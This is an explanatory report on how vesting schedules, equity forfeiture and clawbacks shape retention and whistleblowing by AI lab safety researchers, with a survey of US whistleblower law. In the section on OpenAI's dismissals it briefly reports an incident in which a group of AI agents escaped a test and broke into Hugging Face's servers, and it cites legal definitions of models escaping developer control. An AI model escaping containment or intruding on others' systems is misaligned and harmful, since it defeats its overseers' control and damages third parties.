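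Google DeepMind has lost some of its best-known researchers this way. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI. The next day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, announced a move to Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that some people doubted whether the lab could stay at the forefront. By August, a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind were joining Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026).

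Shazeer had already left Google once, to found the start-up Character.AI. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back in a deal involving the whole start-up, as 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) recounts, but he left again within two years. His own vesting terms are not public, so it is unclear what leaving cost him.

Leaving can cost someone much more if they quit the industry than if they join a rival lab. If the safety researcher leaves at month 24, after the share price has tripled, she loses all $3 million by joining a university or a charity that pays no equity, but nothing if a rival lab offers her a grant that replaces the full amount.

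The same vesting schedule can cost a researcher nothing if they move to a lab they think is safer, but a large sum if they leave the field because they think no lab should be building these systems. It may also lead people who are worried about safety to switch labs when they would have preferred to leave the field.

### Staff who are already rich

Unvested equity should matter less to someone who already has a lot of money she can spend. An extra $1 million makes someone with $200,000 six times as wealthy, but adds only 5% to the wealth of someone with $20 million.

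Many people in the industry are now in the richer group. Fortune (2026) reports that after SpaceX listed, roughly 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each. Anthropic's staff can increasingly sell their shares too, as the lock-ups expire.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that the sums involved could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission. Fortune China (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic has started asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, posting anonymously, reported answering, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0".

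The question is somewhat realistic, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has a duty to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. But it is a flawed way to select staff, because candidates can guess which answer the company wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Anthropic would learn more from what people do when real money is at stake.

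Unvested equity may also do more to keep wealthy staff than the arithmetic implies. The chief executives in the accounting study were presumably already well off, yet many more of them left when they could take an extra $0.8 million with them.

Vested shares can discourage an employee from leaving while she can't sell them. Someone with $20 million of vested shares in a private company may have very little cash. If her contract lets the company cancel those shares or exclude her from the next tender offer, she has more to lose by leaving than a newer colleague with less equity. Once she has sold the shares, the money makes it easier for her to leave.

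### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because of his fears about AI. In his resignation post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills published an interview with him.

He left after four months, two months short of the company's vesting cliff, so none of his stock had vested. A headline on Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put his time at the lab at three years, which may include his earlier work at OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

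His resignation shows that a cliff two months away doesn't stop everyone from leaving. The size of his grant is not public, so it is harder to know how much he gave up. If he had held the hypothetical $2 million grant, staying two more months would have brought him $250,000. Collecting the rest would have taken nearly four more years of work, which someone who believes the work is dangerous might not do for any amount of money.

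He also still held equity in OpenAI, which made it easier to leave Anthropic with nothing. It gives him a financial interest in one of Anthropic's main competitors, though his warning was about the whole industry and could have hurt OpenAI too.

Leaving before the cliff probably made Coxon more believable. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Sceptics often dismiss AI researchers' warnings as advertising for the power of their products, but that is a harder charge to make against someone who has just given up his shares. If Anthropic had no cliff, he would have kept a few months' worth of stock, and his claim to have nothing to gain would have been weaker.

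Mills notes that other AI researchers, particularly at Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once they had vested stock. Some may have waited for the stock to vest, while others may have become worried only later in their careers. Reporters also can't count the people who considered resigning, looked at their vesting schedule and stayed. Coxon's case is a counterexample to the claim that unvested equity always keeps people from leaving, but it can't show how often equity has that effect.

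### What the labs' own figures would need to show

Nobody appears to have published recent figures comparing how well each lab retains its safety staff. The available data on where DeepMind's researchers go don't measure retention, because they give the share of departing researchers who join a competitor. That share would be a quarter whether ten of 40 departing researchers joined Anthropic or 100 of 400 did.

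Even a simple retention rate would be hard to interpret. A lab where 90% of safety staff stay for two years might have good vesting terms, a fast-rising share price, interesting work or managers who listen. It might also have hired so many people recently that few have had time to leave.

A lab could use records it already holds to work out whether the cost of leaving keeps staff. It would count voluntary departures by month, separately for safety staff and everyone else, and compare them with each person's vesting dates and the value of their unvested equity. If a lab shortened or removed its cliff only for new hires, it could also compare people hired just before the change with people hired just after it, much as Carranza and Goodman compared July and August hires.

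Anthropic's listing will provide another test over the coming year. If departures jump each time a lock-up expires, that would suggest staff had been waiting to sell, although many could leave first and sell later because they already own the locked shares. A jump would therefore be weak evidence about vesting unless Anthropic separated staff who were waiting to sell from those waiting for more equity to vest.

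### Whether keeping someone who wants to leave helps safety

If a worried safety researcher stays, the lab keeps someone who understands its systems and takes the dangers seriously. If she leaves, she loses access to the models she was testing, and her replacement may know less or worry less.

Some people who share Coxon's fears have decided to stay. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger can presumably do more about the missing plan from inside the company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who are pressing their employers to change. That pressure would be much weaker if they all resigned.

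But these arguments support staying by choice, and a researcher who stays only for her equity may be much less useful. She may work less hard or avoid conflict with managers because she is only waiting for her equity to vest. Her equity also gains value when the company grows quickly, which gives her a reason to scrutinize a model less strictly when it is nearly ready for release.

Forfeiture also tends to keep the wrong people. If two safety researchers are thinking of resigning and each would lose $1 million, the one who cares more about the danger than the money leaves and the other stays. If this happens often enough, the lab's safety team gradually fills with people who are less willing to make sacrifices for safety, even though its retention figures look good. Amodei is reportedly worried about a similar problem.

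A reasonable reply is that the researcher who stays may have a family to support or little money saved, and needing a salary doesn't make someone bad at testing models. A team made up only of people who could afford to give up $1 million would also be strange. But these are better arguments for paying safety staff well than for making them forfeit pay when they leave.

The research on stock options suggests that vesting mostly delays departures, by a few months in one study and up to about three years in another. A delay of a few months probably benefits the lab and the public if a researcher is halfway through testing a model for dangerous abilities and stays to finish. But if her managers have stopped listening to her, staying a few more months is unlikely to achieve much, and people outside the company who might have acted on her concerns will hear them later or not at all.

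## Judging whether forfeiture keeps staff silent

A safety researcher who stays at a lab can still report a danger she finds there. Her equity may discourage her from doing so in four ways:

- The company could dismiss her, and she would forfeit her unvested equity.
- It could cancel her vested equity, if her contract has a clawback term.
- It could refuse to let her sell her shares.
- Her report could damage the company and lower the value of everything she holds.

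### Which threats need a forfeiture term

Only the clawback needs a special term in the contract. The other threats exist under quite ordinary equity plans.

| Threat | Equity at risk | What it depends on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Unvested | Any vesting schedule | When she resigns or all her equity has vested |
| Clawback | Vested | A term that lets the company cancel or recover it | When the company gives up that power |
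| Blocked sale | Vested but unsold | Company control over transfers, which is normal at private companies | When she can sell on a public market |
| Falling price | All of it | Owning equity | When she has sold |

After two years, the researcher with the $2 million grant has $1 million vested and $1 million unvested. She is considering telling an outside group that the lab skipped a safety test. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company would dismiss her for it and a 5% chance that it would cancel her vested equity, her expected losses are $200,000 of unvested equity and $50,000 of vested equity. Deleting the clawback term would remove only the $50,000 loss.

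After an employee resigns, clawback is much of what she still has to fear, so a ban on clawbacks would help former staff more than current staff.

The loss from a blocked sale is harder to estimate, because the employee keeps her shares and they may gain value while she waits. A block hurts her most when she needs cash soon, for example to live on after losing her job or to pay a lawyer.

The University of Georgia summarised a study of 81 companies that whistleblowers had accused of financial misconduct in press reports. In the five days around the reports, the companies' shares returned 2.84% less on average than other firms' shares. The gap was 7.3% when whistleblowers alleged that managers had manipulated profit figures. On $2 million of equity, gaps of that size would cost the researcher $56,800 and $146,000.

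The accused companies' shares also stayed weak long after the reports, so the full loss could be larger. But the misconduct itself probably caused much of the fall, and investors might have discovered it anyway. A warning that an AI model is dangerous could lower the developer's share price less, or not at all, if investors take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

A fall in the share price also hurts a researcher's colleagues. If the $232 billion that Anthropic's employees reportedly held at its listing fell by 2.84%, they would lose about $6.6 billion in total. Even a researcher who doesn't care about her own shares may hesitate to speak out if it could cause her colleagues such a loss.

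An anonymous report protects her from dismissal, a clawback and a blocked sale as long as the company never works out who made it, but her shares could still fall in price. She could sell them before reporting, but trading on secret information about the company is generally illegal.

### Option grants at companies that misreported

The main evidence that equity keeps staff silent comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Their sample was 784 cases at 663 companies that shareholders sued in US class actions between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*.

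The finance magazine CFO reported that during the alleged misreporting, these companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group of companies.

The misreporting companies also granted more options in the years they misreported than in other years, which helps rule out the explanation that they had always been unusually generous with options.

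Call and colleagues then looked only at the misreporting companies. Those where no employee blew the whistle had granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at companies where someone did. They concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to keep quiet.

Options could plausibly keep employees silent about misreporting. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so employees with options gain while it lasts and lose money if someone exposes it. An employee fired for reporting it may also forfeit unvested options. The study could not separate these two effects because it had no data on when the options vested. It also did not test whether threatening to cancel vested equity keeps employees silent.

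In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations.

Several other explanations also fit the figures. For example, a company short of cash may pay staff in options instead of salary, and may also be tempted to make its accounts look better than they are. Its option grants would then rise during the misreporting even if the company had no intention of silencing staff.

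Staff may also be keener to accept options when false accounts make the company look successful. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* (Scheetz, Wall and Wilson) cites earlier research suggesting that employers pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's value.

Company size could explain part of the gap in whistleblowing. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their shares, and they have more employees who might report something. Comparing the two averages can't show whether options kept staff quiet or whether there were fewer employees to report anything.

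Granting options to thousands of people is also an odd way to silence the few who understand the accounts, since a company could pay just those few. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, looked at accounting staff in particular. The patterns they found were stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from misreporting, so the effect of a junior employee's pay may depend on what her bosses want.

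The sample could also leave out companies where staff stayed silent, because it includes only companies that shareholders sued. If everyone at a company kept quiet, shareholders may never have sued it. The study is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how many people stay silent because of their equity.

### Experiments on stock and reporting

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers can decide who holds which kind of stock. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in stock they were free to sell. According to Scheetz and colleagues' summary, the managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle.

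A critic of vesting might expect the opposite. Rose and colleagues suggest that managers who are free to sell their shares may prefer to keep quiet about a fraud and sell before it comes to light. Managers who can't sell yet will still own their shares when it does, so they may gain if someone stops the fraud early.

Scheetz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with stock options. They asked 211 people who had received options to read about a manager who discovers that a more senior manager is hiding expenses to inflate profits. Options made up about 80% of the first manager's yearly pay. The participants rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

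The experiment varied whether the first quarter of the options vested the next day or in four years, and whether buying a share with an option cost $20 or $40. The share price was $30, so only the $20 options were worth using.

People were most willing to report when their valuable options were due to vest the next day, with an average rating of 6.04. The next highest average, 5.80, was for people whose options were years from vesting and not worth exercising. If people kept quiet to protect their options, the first group should have been among the least willing to report.

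There is a less admirable explanation for the high rating. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud. When asked, 85% said they realised that this was insider trading.

The researchers also gave the scenario to 216 salaried employees without mentioning options. Their average rating was 5.85, compared with 5.69 among the option holders, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan. That support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point. The paper was also a draft under substantial revision, and saying in a survey that you would report your boss is easier than doing it.

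Neither experiment closely matches conditions at an AI lab. The hotline in the options experiment was anonymous, which removed most of the fear of dismissal, and neither experiment appears to have included a clawback for speaking out. Employees of private companies may also behave differently. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) notes earlier research that found them less likely to blow the whistle than employees of public companies.

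The larger difference is that accounting fraud usually harms shareholders in the end, while the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall mostly on people outside the company. An employee who has to keep her shares may therefore want someone to stop a fraud. But releasing a dangerous model quickly could raise the share price, so a lab employee waiting for her equity to vest may have a financial reason to stay quiet that the managers in the fraud experiments did not have.

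### Paying people to report

A cash reward for reporting works against the incentive equity gives staff to stay silent. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for example, US financial regulators can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties they collect.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on rewards for reporting law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. Such law-breaking is closer to the AI case than accounting fraud is. Rewards made people significantly more likely to report. They also did little to weaken other motives, such as wanting other people's approval, even though some people may feel less virtuous about doing the right thing for money.

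The prospect of other people's approval or disapproval made participants more likely to report in some circumstances and less likely in others. At a lab where colleagues all own shares, the people whose opinion matters most to a researcher may be the ones who would lose money if the researcher reported.

Rewards can also reduce reporting. Scheetz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become much less willing to report when a case falls short of the threshold for a reward. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model in which a manager finds a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. In the model, managers share what they know when rewards are moderate but withhold it when rewards are very large, and fewer problems get fixed or reported.

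This is a theoretical model rather than a test of real companies, but the risk is easy to imagine at a lab. Safety staff can only report what they know, and a manager worried about a multimillion-dollar award might stop inviting them to meetings.

A reward would also have to be large to make up for lost equity. If the researcher expects to lose $1 million of unvested equity, an award of 10% of the penalty would cover the loss only if the penalty were at least $10 million, and a 30% award only if it were at least about $3.3 million. She would lose the equity at once, while the award might take years or never arrive. A lab can also create a serious danger without breaking a law, in which case there would be no penalty to share.

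### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit AI evaluator, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

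Each of the three gave a different account of OpenAI's reasons. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job."

Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers.

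In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. They write that she asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. By Wang's account, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

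In the letter, they also deny that any of them leaked information about OpenAI's models to the press. They write that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

OpenAI disputes this version of events. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's claim that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the specific violations or connect them to METR.

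A company can have good reasons to limit what its staff share, even with people who work on safety. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could help a competitor or an attacker. But OpenAI has published no evidence that the three broke a clear rule, and they say the company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. An outsider can't tell from the public evidence who is right.

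In 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling future AI systems. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two were supposed to have leaked.

Nobody appears to have reported what happened to the three researchers' equity in 2026, and their letter does not mention it. Under ordinary vesting terms, they would have forfeited whatever had not vested. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so if she had one grant that vested evenly over four years, at most 21 months of it could have vested. She would have lost at least 56% of the grant, or $1.125 million of the hypothetical $2 million.

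OpenAI promised in 2024 never to cancel vested units, and there is no public sign that it threatened to do so in this case. All three criticised the company publicly within about a week of the news, so if it did threaten them privately, the threat did not keep them silent.

### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI handled them, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They write that if behaviour that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups that "you could be next".

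The people making this claim are in a dispute with the company, and no survey or count of internal reports supports it. But the claim is plausible, and they probably still know many people at OpenAI. Suppose a colleague with $1 million of unvested equity used to think there was a 1% chance that talking to an outside evaluator would get her fired. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 10%, her expected loss from talking rises from $10,000 to $100,000, even though her contract hasn't changed.

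A dismissal can have this effect even if it was justified, because colleagues who don't know the reason may assume the worst. OpenAI may have decent reasons to withhold the details, including the privacy of the people it dismissed and the risk of a lawsuit. It could still do what the letter asks and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. Employees who know the rules have less reason to stay silent about things they are allowed to discuss.

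### Staff who spoke out and kept their jobs

Many AI researchers criticise their employers openly and keep their equity. Curi describes company policies that let researchers say more or less what they like on social media. After some researchers at OpenAI criticised a political group that opposed AI regulation, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million.

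In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition on controlling the speed of AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, roughly a tenth of its staff. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

These cases make it hard to argue that unvested equity silences everyone, but the people who speak most freely often have the least to fear. Curi reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting schedules. A lab that fired one of these researchers would struggle to replace them, and a rival would probably replace the equity they forfeited. A junior employee who runs safety tests has much less protection.

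Signing a petition is also safer than most ways of speaking out, since a company can't easily dismiss 394 people. A signature expresses an opinion, such as that AI development is too fast, without revealing secrets, whereas an employee who tells METR about a failed test is disclosing information. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over information, so its tolerance of opinions is weak evidence of how it would treat staff who disclosed a fact.

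*AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from November 24, less than two months after the dismissals, that drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The number of sources suggests that the dismissals did not silence all staff. But the sources were anonymous, which could be because they feared for their jobs or simply because they had promised confidentiality.

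### What public cases can't show

OpenAI's old exit agreements are still the best evidence that a clawback threat affects people's behaviour. Most departing staff signed them, although Daniel Kokotajlo refused. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people the threat silenced, because some who signed may have had no criticism to make and would have signed anyway to leave on good terms.

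In May 2024 OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, but not those whose agreements were mutual. A researcher could count how often people in each group criticised the company before and after that date. If only the released group became more critical, the clauses had probably kept some of them quiet. People with mutual agreements may have been more senior, which could skew the comparison. It also couldn't separate the effect of the threat to their equity from that of the promise not to disparage.

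A lab could commission an anonymous survey asking current staff whether they have held back a safety concern in the past year and why, then compare the answers of people with a lot of unvested equity and people with little. An outside organisation would have to run the survey, since staff who are afraid of their employer are unlikely to admit it in a survey the employer runs.

Without figures like these, outsiders know only about the employees who spoke. Suppose ten employees know that a lab skipped a safety test. If one tells a reporter, the public hears about her and perhaps about the test, but not about the nine who kept quiet. If nobody speaks, the public doesn't learn that there was anything to report.

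## Checking what protects an employee who reports a danger

An employee who reports a danger at an AI lab can win a retaliation claim only if some law protects that particular report. She can test any law with the same four checks:

1. What is she reporting?
2. Whom does she tell?
3. Does the law cover someone in her position?
4. What could a court give back if she won?

That law does not protect an employee whose report fails any of the first three, however serious the danger. The fourth matters a lot to someone whose pay is mostly equity.

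The US has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected railway staff, food workers and some other groups, but has passed no whistleblower law specific to AI. Lab staff therefore rely mainly on California law and federal securities law.

### Reporting a broken law

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. The section forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a breach of federal, state or local law, even if she is wrong about the law. It covers reports to a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not to a journalist.

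The rules on proof favour the employee. She only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024, California courts have presumed retaliation if the company acts against her within 90 days of the report, unless it can show otherwise.

These rules matter because a company can usually give another reason for firing someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

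An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages, plus a penalty of up to $10,000. The section doesn't mention equity.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar risk-related criticism, and not to punish it by interfering with vested equity.

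In an example from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a lab's tests show that users can get a new model to plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the lab releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, so an employee who told the government might have had no claim if the lab fired her.

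Some laws already protect employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Illinois protects any employee who reports an activity of her employer that she believes in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York law and the federal law for government staff have similar rules. A researcher in Chicago may therefore have better protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

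One argument for protecting only reports of a breach concerns trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. As a compromise, federal law protects an employee from being sued or prosecuted for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a researcher who sends an agency detailed test results about a lawful model could face a trade-secret claim as well as dismissal.

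### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, answers part of the letter's objection. It protects certain staff at frontier developers who report either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk"
- a violation of SB 53's own safety rules

For a risk to count as catastrophic, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind: the model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, escapes its developer's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An ordinary cyberattack in which a person directs the model through each step may not qualify, however much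 damage it causes.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold and prefer the broader federal wording. They leave out the second route, which may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report a breach of state law without estimating how many people might die, and section 1102.5 protects that report too. The lab in Bullock and Arnold's example might now be breaking the law when it misdescribes its tests, at least if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold.

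SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies. An engineer who keeps the servers running and happens to see a disturbing result may not, though section 1102.5 would still protect her if she suspected a violation of the law. SB 53's protection does not cover contractors.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and can award legal fees, but the law sets no formula for lost pay and doesn't mention equity.

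### When the danger is also a securities matter

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress or to a manager. An unsafe model isn't securities fraud in itself, but telling investors that it passed tests it had failed might be.

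Sarbanes-Oxley coverage depends largely on whether the employer is a public company. Google and Meta staff have it, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed. OpenAI's staff generally don't have it yet, unless they can claim as employees of a contractor to a public company. The Supreme Court extended the law to contractors' staff in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), but it is unclear how much this helps people whose work has little to do with the public company's shareholders.

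An employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley is entitled to whatever makes her whole, including reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses. She normally has 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, so she can lose the claim while still negotiating her exit.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 doubles back pay and generally gives employees at least six years to file a claim, but only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation. Sanford Wadler, the top lawyer at the laboratory-equipment company Bio-Rad, reported suspected bribery inside the company and was fired. A jury awarded him $2.96 million in lost pay, which the trial court doubled under Dodd-Frank. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that internal reports don't qualify for Dodd-Frank protection, an appeals court reversed the doubling. He kept the original award and $5 million in punitive damages under California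 law.

SEC Rule 21F-17 applies even before anyone has reported. It forbids any action to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. It has also used the rule against private companies. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up the right to whistleblower awards.

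According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, including one against J.P. Morgan Securities with an $18 million penalty. That case concerned agreements with clients, so it is weak evidence of the likely fine for silencing staff. The SEC can fine a company under the rule, but an employee cannot sue under it and needs another law to recover lost equity.

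In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule by failing to exempt reports of securities violations to the agency. They reportedly also objected to terms requiring staff to get the company's consent before giving regulators confidential information. OpenAI had promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, before the complaint became public. No SEC case against OpenAI over the complaint had surfaced by early December 2026. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it could have closed the matter or still be considering it.

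The table compares these laws with a federal bill that would cover AI specifically.

| Law | What she can report | Whom she can tell | Who is covered | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | A suspected breach of any US law | Government, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Employees in California | Damages and a small penalty |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | An order against retaliation, and legal fees |
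| Sarbanes-Oxley | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agency, Congress or a manager | Staff of public companies and some contractors | Her job, back pay and other losses |
| Dodd-Frank | A suspected securities violation | The SEC | People who have reported to the SEC | Her job, double back pay and legal costs |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a serious danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Current and former staff and contractors | Her job, double back pay and other damages |

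### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would fill much of the gap that the letter identified. It would protect employees who report an "AI violation", defined as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

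The employee would need only a reasonable belief that what she reports fits one of these categories. She would complain first to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the Department didn't decide within 180 days. The rules on proof resemble California's.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports lab insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published suggested amendments in July 2026. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis named after the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. They argue that a whistleblower would otherwise have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response at all.

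The first part of this seems overstated, because a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate would be enough. But the wording could cause trouble for an employee who reports a danger promptly. If she tells her manager the day she finds it and the manager fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected legal violations, so a company might argue that an employee acted unlawfully if she gave an agency secrets about a danger that broke no law. She could answer that the company's inaction is a violation under the bill. Congress could settle this by adding an express immunity.

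The bill would not protect reports to journalists or watchdog groups. Nor would it protect a lab employee's conversations with METR, the outside evaluator at the centre of one of OpenAI's 2026 dismissals, unless they were part of an official investigation. It probably wouldn't protect METR's own staff against the lab either, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement. They would also protect public disclosure when the danger is imminent and serious, or when official channels have failed or would be futile.

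No contract could waive the bill's rights or force an employee into arbitration first. An exit agreement therefore couldn't stop her from reporting a danger to Congress, but it could still restrict what she told a newspaper. The company could also keep a misleading clause in its paperwork and rely on her not consulting a lawyer. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. They recommend a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17.

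### Whether the bill reaches equity

The bill never mentions equity, so its effect depends on how the employee loses it.

The bill would probably make it illegal to cancel a former employee's vested equity because she reported a danger to a regulator. It forbids discrimination in the terms of both employment and "post-employment", and it also forbids threats. The same argument should apply if a company excluded her from a tender offer as punishment. Sayidali and colleagues are less confident, and propose a sentence that would expressly make equity clawbacks a form of retaliation.

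A clawback rule limited to retaliation would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo much. He risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which isn't a report to a regulator or a manager. The rule would start to protect someone in his position only after a protected report. A ban on silencing agreements would have covered the papers OpenAI gave him.

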